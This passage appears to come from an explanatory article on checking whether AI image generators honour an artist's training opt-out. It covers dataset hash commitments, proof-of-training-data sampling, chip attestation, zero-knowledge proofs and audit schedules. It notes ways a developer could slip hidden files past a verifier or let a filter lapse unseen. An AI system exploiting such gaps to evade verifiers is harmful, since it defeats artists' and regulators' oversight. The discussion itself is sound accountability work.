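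To commit to a whole dataset, the developer calculates a hash for every file, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash is left. It publishes that final hash before training. If it later adds, removes or alters a file, the dataset's final hash will no longer match the published one. To prove that one of a billion files was in the original dataset, the developer needs to supply only about 30 intermediate hashes, because 30 rounds of pairing can cover 2^30 files, just over a billion.

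Suppose the developer's dataset contains Lind's original file of her harbor painting and the poster shop's resized scan of her night market painting. She hashes her original files of both paintings and asks the developer to check the dataset for those hashes.

| Painting | Hash of Lind's file | Hash in the dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 9c41… | 9c41… | Match |
| Night market | 52fa… | b07e… | No match |

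The match proves that the harbor file was on the list. If the developer trained on everything listed, it also proves that the developer used the file. The second result proves only that her exact night-market file wasn't on the list. The resized scan, which looks the same to a person, was on it. An inspector with access to the files can still find the scan with a content fingerprint, and can use the hash to confirm that these are the files the developer committed to.

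The computing required is not an obstacle. A billion pictures of 200 kilobytes each come to 200 terabytes, which one processor could hash in less than two and a half days at a gigabyte per second. Web browsers already use similar hash-based public logs, with billions of entries, to check websites' security certificates. Yet none of the summaries from Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe contains such a commitment.

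### Linking the data to the model

A commitment fixes the list of files but doesn't show that the developer trained on those files and no others. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a "proof of training data" to close this gap. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training and commits to the data, its order and the random numbers the run will use. A verifier then picks some stretches of the run, repeats them, and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next.

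This check works best against large deceptions. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 10 of them at random. If the developer used hidden data in 100 stretches, the verifier has about a 65% chance of picking at least one. If the developer put all 340 of Lind's files into a single stretch, the chance is 1%. Even if the verifier repeats that stretch, it might not notice the files. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated run never matches exactly and the verifier has to permit small differences. The effect of a few hundred pictures among a billion could easily be small enough to fall within that limit.

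The verifier also needs access to the data and the weights, and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training. The researchers tested their method on small language models such as GPT-2, which is weak evidence that it would work on a current image generator.

Attested hardware could replace the repeated training. An attesting chip computes a hash of the software loaded onto it and signs the hash with a secret key from its manufacturer. A training program running on such chips could produce a signed record containing the hashes of the dataset it read and the weights it wrote. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's physical security and the program itself, which is a lot to assume when the developer owns the machines. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from some widely used processors.

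Attestation could also show which model and filter handled a request. The provider would return each picture with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, filter and blocklist. An inspector could compare these with the hashes of the versions an auditor had tested. Apple has used attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service since 2024, so that iPhones send AI requests only to servers running publicly listed software. The method can therefore work in a large commercial service, although Apple doesn't use it to enforce artists' opt-outs.

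A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust the chip. The provider would publish a commitment to its weights and then prove, without revealing the weights, that a model with those weights produced a given output. In 2024 a system called zkLLM produced such proofs for a language model with 13 billion weights, taking up to 15 minutes for each one. That might be fast enough to check a few disputed pictures, but not 10 million a day.

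Neither method shows that the filter works. A provider could prove that every request went through a filter with Nora Lind's name on its list, even if prompts describing her style still got past it.

### Complaints, audits and updates

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a separate one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool could matter more for training opt-outs, because an employee may know that the company skipped its own filter, which Lind can only suspect. Under the procedural rules, a company that builds on someone else's model and complains to the Commission can comment before the resulting case is dropped, but artists have no equivalent right. A better procedure would give Lind a case number, a deadline and a written answer stating which versions the provider had checked.

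Independent auditors can test more than any artist could, but each audit covers only the versions the auditor examined. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a provider's steering suppresses Lind's style in 98% of test pictures. In April the provider replaces the text encoder. The steering program still subtracts the old direction for her name, but that direction may represent something else in the new encoder. Her style could then return even though the configuration record still shows the control as on.

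The same can happen when a provider fine-tunes an edited model or installs a new prompt-rewriting program. The EU's training summary wouldn't reveal it, because the summary covers data and not whether a control still works. Updates to the summary have the same limit. Developers must make them every six months if they train on additional data that changes the summary's content, or sooner if the change is significant.

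Checking at fixed intervals leaves long gaps. If a control fails for 10 days in a year and the auditor tests it on four randomly chosen days, the chance of catching the failure is about 11%. Testing on 52 random days raises it to 79%. Automated tests could run that often at little cost, using a fixed set of prompts for comparison and some new ones the provider hasn't seen.

An audit report should include the hashes of the model, filter and blocklist it covers, and the provider should repeat the tests whenever one of them changes. On a busy service, the blocklist might change every day, so a full audit each time would be excessive. The provider could instead run a short automatic test after adding each name and bring in the outside auditor only when the model or the filter changes. For an open-weight model, the auditor can certify only the published files.
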